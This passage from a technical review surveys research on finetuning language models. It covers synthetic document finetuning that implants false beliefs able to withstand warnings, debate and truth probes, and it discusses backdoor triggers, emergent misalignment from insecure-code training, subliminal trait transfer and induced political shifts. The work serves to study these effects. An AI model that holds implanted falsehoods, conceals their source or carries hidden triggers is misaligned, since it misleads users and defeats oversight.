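AlphaEdit may have failed because of how it stores facts. It stores each new fact under the vector at the last token of the subject, and that vector also represents everything earlier in the sentence. A sentence with enough background to make sense by itself therefore gives a noisy key, while a short one doesn't connect to the rest of the story. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had much the same problem, since they stored employers under the whole preceding biography. Generating many more rewrites of each fact didn't help. However, AlphaEdit was designed to replace single facts, and this comparison gives little evidence about how well it does that.

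### Defending the claim

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues warned the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text supporting the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns.

The prompted models often gave up the claim under this pressure. SDF models mostly kept it, and the warning lowered their agreement with it only slightly. In debates, they often tried to persuade the opponent, citing details from the universe context. Egregious claims were again the exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

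More thinking time made almost no difference to whether the model gave the implanted answers. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that can reason in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens about the question, the reliability of its knowledge and possible contradictions. One transcript mentions that 350°F is common advice but still ends with 450°F. The model switched sides while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer, in either direction, so it usually ended with the answer it mentioned first. The researchers suggest that current training doesn't reward models for questioning their own beliefs. If that is right, a model trained to question its beliefs might abandon the same claims.

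In three families of open models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models held the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. Among OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the largest adopted the false claims most strongly. These models were finetuned on invented conversations because OpenAI's finetuning service doesn't accept plain documents.

### What the probes found

The internal test used two kinds of linear probe. The team trained the standard probe on the edited model's layer 35 activations, using true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to the implanted claims and counted a success only if it classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

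SDF passed the standard probe test on most claims, but so did prompting. A model can therefore pass the test and still drop the claim as soon as someone argues with it, so passing is weak evidence of belief, even for SDF.

The adversarial version is stricter. The team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into one model, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and also used 20 facts it hadn't been trained on. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. Such a probe has a good chance of finding any single direction in the activations that marks implanted falsehoods as false.

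The probe succeeded on most SDF claims, but it failed on all the claims about events after the training data ends and on three of the five about earlier events. The three failures on earlier events are more informative, because the pretraining text presumably contained the truth about those events. A model that has never read anything about Indonesia and BRICS in 2025 has no knowledge that could contradict the claim, so a probe may have nothing to find.

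A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The team broke one adversarial probe into more interpretable parts and found that it responded partly to how ordinary a statement seemed and partly to whether the statement was about a hypothetical situation. The synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on this quirk. Users can exploit it too, since a finetuned model often named the implanted claim when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs.

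### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Whether SDF works depends largely on how plausible the claim is before training. Slocum and colleagues tested two measures of plausibility. The base model's rating of each claim from 1 to 10 predicted success poorly. The probability that the base model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question predicted it much better, accounting for close to 60% of the variation in success between claims on most tests.

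More documents help implant egregious claims, but they have to be distinct. At 10,000 documents, the models already affirmed most of the more plausible claims when asked directly. The team then kept the number of training steps fixed and cut the set from 40,000 unique documents to 2,000, so the model saw each one many more times. This did not reduce belief in plausible claims, but for one egregious claim, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%.

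The interference account of forgetting would predict some of this, since the base model's probability for the false answer roughly measures how small a lead the right answer has. But if only that lead mattered, the same answer should win in both settings, and the gravity model used the false law in one and rejected it in the other. More likely, the documents changed the model's answers to questions about gravity much more than its ability to spot errors in other people's text, which draws on a lot of physics that training didn't change.

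### What the documents need

Because a language model writes the documents, researchers can change one property at a time. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, referred to the claim vaguely and contained obvious gaps such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude repair one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context brought large improvements, as did making them reinforce the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less.

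The reputation of the sources hardly mattered either. The models believed the claim equally often whether the documents were rewritten to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

The team fixed the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that yielded only paraphrases of the universe context. More variety made little difference when the model was asked about the claim directly, but it helped greatly on indirect tests that required using the claim, such as Fermi estimates. O'Neill and colleagues found the same pattern with short facts.

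Other comparisons point the same way:

- Documents beat plain explanatory text about the claim, even with the same number of tokens.
- One round of revision improved the documents, but a second did nothing or made them slightly worse.
- Invented conversations worked as well as documents if the loss covered the user's messages as well as the replies, and less well if it covered only the replies.
- The model that writes the text can also matter. Back and colleagues found that adapters learned more from text written by a stronger model.

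The size of the adapter matters less than the amount of training. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass through the 40,000 documents, but after ten passes it implanted the claims strongly. One claim and its background contain little information compared with the capacity that Tan and colleagues measured, so the limit here is how quickly a small adapter learns.

The marker and the web pages are meant to stop a finetuned model from bringing up the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, models trained on an implanted story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, sometimes mentioned the drug when a user asked what to consider before a career in healthcare policy. Every document in the set is about the same topic, so raising the probability of that topic everywhere lowers the loss, much like the constant shift in the single-layer arithmetic. With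 a marker at the start of each document, the model can learn to raise that probability only after the marker. Adding the marker reduced stray mentions more than adding web pages alone did, without much loss of belief in the claim.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that this training leaves readable traces inside the model. It also reports that training on fewer documents or mixing in more unrelated text can reduce the traces, but that doing so also affects how far the model sides with the false claim.

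### Documents that deny their own claim

Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. A stronger version also summarised the story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even though the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. The results for plausible claims suggest that SDF does not work by persuading the model, because a warning should prevent persuasion.

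*Negation Neglect*, a paper from May 2026, found that models trained on documents that labelled claims false mostly came to believe those claims. Belief rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% after, compared with 92.4% after training on documents without any warning. When a model only read the labelled documents in its prompt, they didn't mislead it.

The next-token loss helps explain this result. Where a document gives the baking temperature, the loss falls if the model gives "450" a higher probability, regardless of a notice several hundred tokens earlier. The update associates "450" with the vector at that position, which mostly represents cakes and ovens, so a later question about cakes leads the model to recall the number without the notice. The notice soon becomes easy to predict because it is nearly the same every time, so it contributes little to later updates. When the documents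 are in the prompt, by contrast, the model can attend to the notice while it writes its answer.

On this account, a model should learn a denial better when the denial is part of the claim itself, as in "bakers do not use 450°F", because the model then has to predict the denial at the same place where it would otherwise state the claim.

One change did stop the learning completely. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on invented conversations instead of documents and began each one with a system prompt that gave the false story, labeled it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they tested the model without that prompt, it no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the updates changed a role-playing part of the model but not its normal way of answering.

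A simpler explanation for part of this may be that the model can copy much of each reply from the story in the prompt and so has little left to learn, as in the adapters that Zuo and colleagues trained with the source passage in view. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the notices that summarised the false story also gave the model something to copy from, and it still believed the plausible claims. An instruction to pretend was also less effective at the top of plain documents than in a conversation.

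Knowing about SDF in general didn't protect the models either. A model first trained on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's own description of the method believed the implanted claims as much as it did without that training. The base model also rated many of the training documents as obviously machine-written, yet still absorbed their content. Either the model doesn't assess its training text during training, or the assessment has little influence on the weight updates. Computing an update involves no separate step where such a judgement would apply.

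### One adapter for any claim

SDF needs a new training run for every claim, and Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with a single one. Each of their training documents follows a system prompt that contains a false claim inside a tag. The document treats the claim as true, and the loss covers only the document. In the main version, they trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B on about half a million examples covering 1,025 claims. A user can then put a new claim in the tag and talk to the model as usual. About one example in twenty was an ordinary conversation, because a model trained only on documents often asserted false claims even without the tag.

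The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the claim and never mention the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. An answer that begins with "the provided facts state" therefore counts as a failure. The untrained model scored 0.09 on simple questions because it nearly always named the source when it went along with a claim. The belief rate on claims the model hadn't trained on was 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase.

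More documents per claim helped much less. With 40 claims in training, the rate rose from 0.21 with one document per claim to 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The model seems to learn a general habit of treating the tag's contents as known, which it applies to new claims and learns better from varied claims than from repeated ones.

On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the model came close to one trained by ordinary SDF on the claim in question. In the push-back test, the user asks the model about the claim, objects that reliable sources contradict it, and then insists that authoritative references state the opposite. The model passes only if it asserts the claim at the start and after both objections. The new method did better on this test than prompting the original model, but worse than ordinary SDF. It also did worse on claims about events after the model's training data, which the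 model tended to attribute to the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for following the claim without naming its source. This raised the belief rate, which matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests. But they acknowledge that the reward is almost the same as the measure of belief, so a model could earn it by learning not to mention the tag.

Results from a larger model make the high belief rates harder to interpret. After training on several thousand claims, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of new ones, but at most 20% of the time it did so without citing the prompt. It mostly followed the tag as an instruction.

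The grading can also be lenient. One published example of a successful response concerns the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. The question asks how many years passed between Facebook's founding and Python's invention, "based on this account". The model's reasoning cites "the given account", but the judge still counted the response as not citing the prompt. The question's wording also encourages the model to suppose that the claim is true.

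Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model with the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation in the middle of the model into the words it makes more likely at the output. They counted how often the lens produced words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" while the model answered. These words were frequent in the original model when the tag contained a false claim, but in the trained model they were as rare as when the model recalled true facts. In a model trained by ordinary SDF, the lens showed few of them for the claim the model had learned, but the model still registered other false claims as false.

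That last comparison shows that ordinary SDF didn't simply suppress all signs of doubt. The evidence is weaker for the prompt-conditioned model because its training documents contain no hedging after the tag. Training should therefore make words of doubt unlikely there, whether or not the model takes the claim to be true.

### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

A model that believes an implanted claim should also change its view of the claim's consequences. An experiment tested this on two Llama-3 models, with three and eight billion weights, by using rank-64 LoRA adapters to implant three egregious claims. A linear probe estimated the probability that the model represents a statement as true. For each claim, the experiment compared 20 statements that the claim makes more likely with their negations. The table shows the average change after training.

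| Implanted claim | Model | The claim | Its consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baking instructions | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet, found in 2024 | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

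The smaller model's responses about the consequences shifted in the expected direction for every claim, while the larger model's did so clearly only for the claim about mathematics. The smaller model's responses to unrelated statements also shifted, so some of its apparent inference may be general drift. But the test may also miss some inference, because the links between claims and consequences are loose. For example, one consequence of finding a dwarf planet is that schools updated their science curricula in 2025, and a sensible reader could accept the planet but doubt the curricula.

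Before any finetuning, the probe gave the invented dwarf planet a probability of 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one. Neither model can have known about a discovery that never took place, so the probe was probably responding to how plausible the statement sounded.

In the larger model, the training also shrank the gap between the average probabilities of unrelated true and false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. But training on mathematics problems shrank it to 0.75, while training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left it almost unchanged. The damage may therefore come partly from the unusual kind of text and only partly from its falsehood.

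Sutradhar and Roger found a related side effect when they asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained with ordinary SDF lost much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones and from famous fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. The prompt-conditioned model kept most of this ability. One possible reason is that SDF documents describe invented researchers and institutes as if they existed, and ordinary SDF includes no tag that the model could associate with these descriptions.

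### What it means for a model to believe something

Sutradhar and Roger write that a model believes a fact if it behaves as though it does. Slocum and colleagues also require that the claim resemble genuine knowledge inside the model. Neither definition requires the model to hold the claim in every context, and the gravity example shows that it sometimes doesn't.

A more modest explanation is possible, in which training only makes the model more likely to produce text that agrees with the documents when their topic comes up. Many of the results fit this surface-pattern account as well as they fit belief. Under this account, the model would give answers that match the documents when asked directly, however varied the documents are. It would also defend the claim in a debate by citing invented studies, since the training documents are full of them. Long reasoning should seldom change the answer,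 because once the model has written "450°F" the most likely next sentence agrees with it. The account can also explain why models ignore warnings, since a warning changes little about which words follow one another in the rest of the document.

The standard truth probes don't separate the two accounts either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that such probes may track how coherent or how likely a statement is. Training on 40,000 documents raises the probability the model assigns to the implanted claim and lowers the probability of the true alternative. The same paper found a separate internal signal for statements that people of a past era believed, nearly orthogonal to the direction of its truth probe. A model may therefore be able to represent a claim as accepted in some setting without representing it as true.

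The indirect tests fit the surface-pattern account less well. To estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, the model has to combine the false temperature with what it knows about ovens, and the documents needn't contain that calculation. Varied documents also improved the indirect tests while direct answers stayed the same, so training must affect something other than how readily the model repeats the claim. A defender of the surface-pattern account could argue that varied documents simply attach the claim to more cues, but if the model can use the claim in calculations whenever one of enough cues comes up, the claim does most of what people expect of a belief.

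In some experiments that used SDF for safety tests, models recalled the implanted facts when asked but ignored them in the task that was supposed to depend on them. Writing documents closer to the task's setting reduced this problem. This is consistent with the single-layer formula, which implies that what a model learns in training is tied to the kinds of input it was trained on.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that implanting a belief doesn't make it easier to establish what a model believes. Researchers have to check an implanted claim with the same methods they would use on a base model, and in both cases the model may be playing a role or answer differently in another context. In this view, how much an answer varies with context probably depends mostly on what the belief is about, and less on whether it came from pretraining or finetuning.

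## Opinion and behaviour training: how stances are learned

Synthetic document finetuning teaches a model a claim and its surrounding context. People often want finetuning to make a broader change, such as a more cautious manner or a consistent political leaning. This may need a simpler update than learning a fact does.

An update that teaches a model who owns the ice cream carts has to change its answers to questions about the carts without changing its answers about other owners. An update that teaches a stance doesn't need to be this selective. A model that favours free markets can favour them when it discusses tariffs, rents or pensions, so one constant shift in the residual stream might be enough for all three. In the arithmetic for a single layer, such a shift appears whenever the errors point in the same direction across tokens.

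A steering vector is a very small update. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers, compared with 18,432 for a rank-1 adapter on a single widening matrix. Specifying a stance may also take little information. If a model already represents a thousand attitudes, picking one takes about ten bits, less than a third of what a random ten-digit telephone number takes. This argument works only if the base model already represents the attitude in a form that its later layers use.

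### One direction at every token

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tested whether training finds this simple solution. Out-of-context reasoning means that a model acts on conclusions that its training data implies but never states. They took four tasks from earlier work:

- Risk: the model learns to pick the risky option in many invented scenarios, or always the safe one, without any label saying which is which. The test asks the model to describe its own attitude to risk.
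- Locations: the model learns distances and directions between real cities and an unnamed one, such as "City 12345". The test asks which city it is.
- Functions: the model learns inputs and outputs of a function with a random name. The test asks it to describe the function.
- Backdoor: the model learns to choose riskily when a trigger appears in the prompt and safely otherwise. The test asks whether it has such a trigger.

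Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on only the MLP layers of Google's Gemma 3 12B. Some adapters covered every layer, and others covered just the narrowing matrix of a single layer's MLP. For the risk task, an adapter on layer 22 alone did as well as one on all layers. For locations and functions, the all-layer adapters learned almost nothing that carried over to the test, while some single-layer adapters did well. The researchers think the all-layer adapters probably overfitted.

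For each task, they then recorded the vector that the best single-layer adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and at the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson chasing the French fleet before Trafalgar. Among the 780 pairs of these 40 vectors, the cosine was almost always close to 1 or −1. A rank-64 adapter can write in 64 independent directions, and two random directions in a 64-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.1. The adapter was therefore using essentially one direction, even on unrelated text.

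This measurement does not fully rule out other explanations. It ignores the length and sign of the vectors, so an adapter that wrote a long vector after "City 12345" and a tiny one everywhere else would still score high, even though it would act as a gated rule and not as a constant push. The activations that feed an adapter also tend to share a component, which would raise the cosines for almost any adapter, and the paper does not include a comparison with an adapter trained on an ordinary task.

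In a second test, Wang and colleagues extracted the shared direction from the adapter, fixed its length at the average they had observed, and added it to the base model as an unconditional steering vector. This constant vector reproduced much of what the adapter does, but not all of it. On the function 3x + 2, it matched the adapter in the early layers, but its results varied more between runs and generalised less well.

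Some of the vectors have a readable meaning. The words in the model's output vocabulary closest to the vector from the safety-trained model included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese and Kannada, although "clarinet" was also in the top ten. The vector for Tokyo matched nothing recognisable.

### Vectors trained from scratch

If the adapter amounts to a steering vector, training a vector directly should work without LoRA. Wang and colleagues froze every weight and trained only a vector added to the output of one MLP layer. In the risk, locations and functions tasks, these vectors did as well as the adapters or better. Their explanation is that the base model already has a representation of the concept, such as caution or Tokyo, which many of its circuits use. Pushing the activations towards that representation lowers the training loss and also changes every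 other behaviour that depends on the representation.

The support for a constant vector comes mainly from the risk task, where the researchers added the vector at the last token before the answer, whatever the question was. In the locations and functions tasks, they added it only at the tokens of the codename, which is closer to a fact about one subject. By choosing those tokens, they supplied the key, so training only had to find the value, whereas a LoRA adapter has to learn both.

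The vectors aren't unique either, since different directions can evidently have much the same effect on behaviour. For "City 12345", adding the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the codename also works in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with this difference. Retraining from a different random start gave yet another direction.

The backdoor task requires the model to behave differently depending on the prompt, but a constant vector added at the last token, with or without the trigger, gave the right choices on nearly all new examples of the training type. The vector probably changes the last token's attention queries so that, if a trigger is present, attention finds it and retrieves information that pushes the model towards risk. To test this, the researchers replaced those queries with the unsteered model's in all layers,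 and the trigger stopped working. The check for the trigger is therefore in the base model's attention, and the vector only exposes it.

The part of the backdoor task that tests out-of-context reasoning is whether the model can report that it has a backdoor. Both the vectors and the adapters scored below the original model on this test, so we can't tell from the task whether some out-of-context reasoning needs more than a vector.

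### Risky bets, insecure code and a word game

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended these results to two more behaviours. One model learned to write insecure code, and another to play a game in which it manipulates the user into saying a secret word. The researchers again asked the finetuned models to describe what they do, for example whether their code is secure. The table gives the share of answers that correctly describe the trained behaviour.

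| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game ("ring") | Word game ("spring") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on one matrix | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The third row is less informative than it looks. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix can only write along a single direction, the column B, so extracting that direction should recover most of the adapter's effect. The rows on either side are stronger evidence, since a single rank-1 adapter and a vector obtained without any adapter each did nearly as well as an adapter on all layers. The small interventions fell furthest behind on the word game, the most complicated of the behaviours.

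Bozoukov and colleagues describe the result as self-awareness. A simpler explanation follows from Wang and colleagues' account. A vector that pushes the model towards the concept of insecure code would make it both write such code and answer "insecure" when asked about its code, without the model having to observe its own behaviour.

The vectors for risk and for insecure code were largely unrelated. Their cosines ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, but this is weak evidence because even two vectors for the same behaviour can have a low cosine. The transfer test is stronger evidence, since vectors from one domain gave the right self-description in the other only 10 to 22% of the time. Removing the insecure-code directions from the risk vectors also left at least 92% of the risk answers intact. A model therefore doesn't seem to have one general switch for reporting its behaviour.

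Steering vectors can also greatly improve skills that a model already has in some form. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer on mathematics problems. On school-level word problems, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as full finetuning. The plain version reached 70.4% with vectors, 74.2% with a rank-4 LoRA adapter and 76.5% with full finetuning. Vectors therefore produced most of the gain in the plain version, and the rest needed updates that depend on the input. A vector is unlikely to teach a model the cast of an invented film, because the base model has no knowledge of it to amplify.

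### How quickly a stance forms

Ordinary finetuning data also gives models stances, even when nobody intends it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this in Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with three to eight billion weights, using full finetuning. At each checkpoint they asked the model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer was for, against or neutral on the topic, and they averaged these over the questions.

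Bhatia and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. The model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and was already near its peak after 9% of the training steps. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its neutral share hardly changed and it became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15. They suggest that WildChat made models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give noncommittal answers.

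Later training on preference data, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers, moved these stances much less. The preferred and rejected answers usually express nearly the same values, so the model can learn little about values from the difference. The early change was fast, as one would expect if a few shared directions carry the stance, but the study measured only the models' answers.

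### Economics answers that change other opinions

A more direct test of breadth is to train a model on opinions about one subject and ask about others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 economics questions and gave them right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers in dry academic prose. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on each version and asked the resulting models about criminal justice, the environment, medicine, cultural taste and other topics that the training data never mentioned. A language model scored how far each answer leaned to the left or right. The table shows the average change from the original model on other topics, where negative numbers mean a move to the right.

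| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace advice that stresses structural causes | 50 | +0.15 |

The shift reached everyday subjects such as holidays and food, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Multiple-choice questions that need no judge showed the same pattern. On a benchmark built from opinion polls, the partisan score moved slightly in the expected direction, from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training.

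Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt produced most of the shift that finetuning caused on economics questions. For the right-leaning data, though, it produced little of the shift on other topics. Finetuning also made extreme answers more common. When Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about" some group, 28% of the answers from the model trained on right-leaning economics contained extreme views, compared with none from the original model.

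Some of this change is a general increase in extremity rather than a shift in one direction. The model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.31 for extremity on prompts that invite hard-left views, compared with 0.11 for the original model, and 0.28 on prompts that invite hard-right views. The model trained on left-leaning economics was more one-sided, scoring 0.37 on the hard-left prompts and 0.17 on the hard-right ones. Even training on balanced answers moved the model somewhat to the right of where it started.

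The steering-vector account predicts an effect this broad. Models trained on right-leaning answers also preferred turning right, stirring clockwise and the starboard side, which supports the account because it suggests that the training acted on something political and physical "right" have in common.

But a single left–right direction can't explain all the results. A model trained on a classical music snob's answers gave conservative answers about transgender people but moved to the left on the environment. The right-leaning economics model entertained racial theories when the question had an academic tone, yet resisted conspiracy theories. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers a kind of person from the data, such as a professor with contrarian views, and answers as that person would. One direction could still represent such a persona, but they didn't look at activations. OpenAI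 doesn't disclose how its finetuning service works, so it isn't publicly known whether these GPT-4.1 models used LoRA.

With LoRA on Gemma-3 12B, the shifts were smaller, at −0.04 and +0.09. For GPT-4.1, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the left-leaning shift, but it remained significant in all ten topic categories. The right-leaning shift remained significant in only two.

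### Sports loyalties

Finetuning can shift a model's political views in a different direction from the one the training data seems to suggest. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two rank-32 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about a hundred examples each. In every example, someone asks for the model's favourite sports team and the model names one. The examples for one adapter named only teams from the American South, and those for the other named only teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

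He asked nine political questions with answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of them. Both finetuned models spread their answers widely and sometimes differed sharply from the original, such as answering 1 for support of gay marriage instead of a near-certain 9. But the southern and coastal models resembled each other, and neither leaned consistently left or right. Both supported gun rights more than the original model, and both supported abortion.

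Most of this probably happens because every example in both data sets answers a question about a preference with a definite preference, while the original model usually explains that it has no opinions. An adapter that learned to state preferences would change the political answers without learning any political views. Pletenev and colleagues saw something similar when teaching their model one new fact eliminated most of its refusals to answer. The finetuned models also gave confused or contradictory reasons for their ratings, so damage from finetuning may explain part of the spread. Terry raises both possibilities himself.

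Without the second adapter, the southern model's rating of gay marriage could have looked like evidence that the model had inferred conservative views. The economics experiment is easier to interpret because its left-leaning and right-leaning data moved the model in opposite directions.

### Opinion documents and stated preferences

All the stance experiments so far trained the model on its own side of a conversation. In document finetuning, someone else holds the opinion, or the text describes a world in which the opinion is reasonable. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, compares the two kinds of training.

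In one half of *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models learned from liberal or conservative conversations that state beliefs outright. This shifted their answers to political questions, though the shift was smaller for questions further from the training topics. It also affected their results on a practical task that measures gender bias. In the other half, models learned from synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the sentiment of their answers to direct questions on these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks.

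The paper concludes that training on stated preferences carries over to a model's actions more readily than training on beliefs implanted as facts. This fits the difference between stances and facts, since documents about overdiagnosis may teach a model facts about hospitals without changing how it gives advice. But the two sides of the comparison also differ in subject, format and practical task, so the kind of belief may not explain the result.

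Format alone could explain some of the gap. *From Style to Facts*, a large finetuning study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that knowledge generalised much better from question-and-answer data than from documents or articles. Documents also lack the chat markers where Loos and Eberle found much of their adapters' effect, so a stance learned from documents must be tied to something else, most likely the topic. Nobody has tested this explanation on opinion documents.

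### Rank and a misaligned persona

Most of the evidence for steering vectors comes from LoRA, which restricts the update to a few directions. LoRA might learn a constant shift in the activations because this restriction prevents it from learning anything more detailed. If so, full finetuning should produce narrower changes.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data also misbehaves on unrelated questions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, using either LoRA or full finetuning, and then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. They also estimated a persona direction, the difference between the average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. For each finetuned model, they measured the cosine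 between this direction and the overall change in the model's activations.

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full finetuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Drake and Eberstadt think capacity explains this. In their view, a rank-1 adapter can't hold a detailed solution for writing insecure code, so training falls back on a careless or malicious persona that the model already has and that happens to write such code. With more directions available, training builds a solution that only affects code. The tendency to write insecure code did rise with rank, though unevenly.

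Full finetuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona direction, with an average cosine of −0.065 over four runs, compared with −0.073 for insecure code. The change of sign therefore comes with full finetuning on code of either kind and isn't evidence that the model was resisting a harmful lesson. Drake and Eberstadt also derived the persona direction from LoRA models that had become misaligned, which makes a positive cosine more likely for LoRA. However, adapters trained on secure code had a cosine near zero, so the method doesn't produce positive values for every adapter.

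Two other results limit how far the pattern extends. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of the model, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank, with no peak at low ranks. In the 32-billion-weight version, full finetuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time. Steering the model away from the persona direction during this finetuning roughly doubled misalignment, from 24% to 50%, in three separate runs. Full finetuning can therefore change behaviour broadly, at least when the data is openly harmful, and steering away from the persona direction doesn't always prevent it.

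### Traits carried by number sequences

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. The researchers give a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and finetune a student model on the rest. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, without the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

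In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested when subliminal learning happens by finetuning Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number sequences. Transfer was strongest at middle LoRA ranks, around 8 for the cat preference and 64 for the eagle preference, and weaker at lower and higher ranks. Full finetuning produced no transfer.

The trait also depended on the system prompt used in the student's training. The table shows how often rank-32 students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. The original model mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

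| System prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |

Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens and found that its effect came mostly from the MLP layers in the first half of the model, at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. For ranks below 64, keeping only the largest rank-one term of the adapter's update preserved most of the effect.

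This qualifies the idea of a constant vector, because the adapter writes a single direction at a particular token, much as an adapter that stores a fact about a film writes it at the actor's name. The trait looks constant to a user because the system prompt is the same in every conversation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) compares subliminal learning to learning a new system prompt. Training and testing with the same extended system prompt made the effect much stronger and produced it even in Llama-3 models, which hardly show it under the usual training setup.

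### Replies to the LoRA explanation

Researchers disagree about whether LoRA is responsible for the transfer of traits from teacher to student. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) gives the teacher its bias by adding a steering vector to its activations, without a system prompt. The students acquired the trait under full finetuning as well as LoRA, and also with plain gradient descent after enough search over training settings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) agrees that a steering vector passes from teacher to student, but found that transfer from prompted teachers needed both low rank and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Attempts with plain gradient descent failed.

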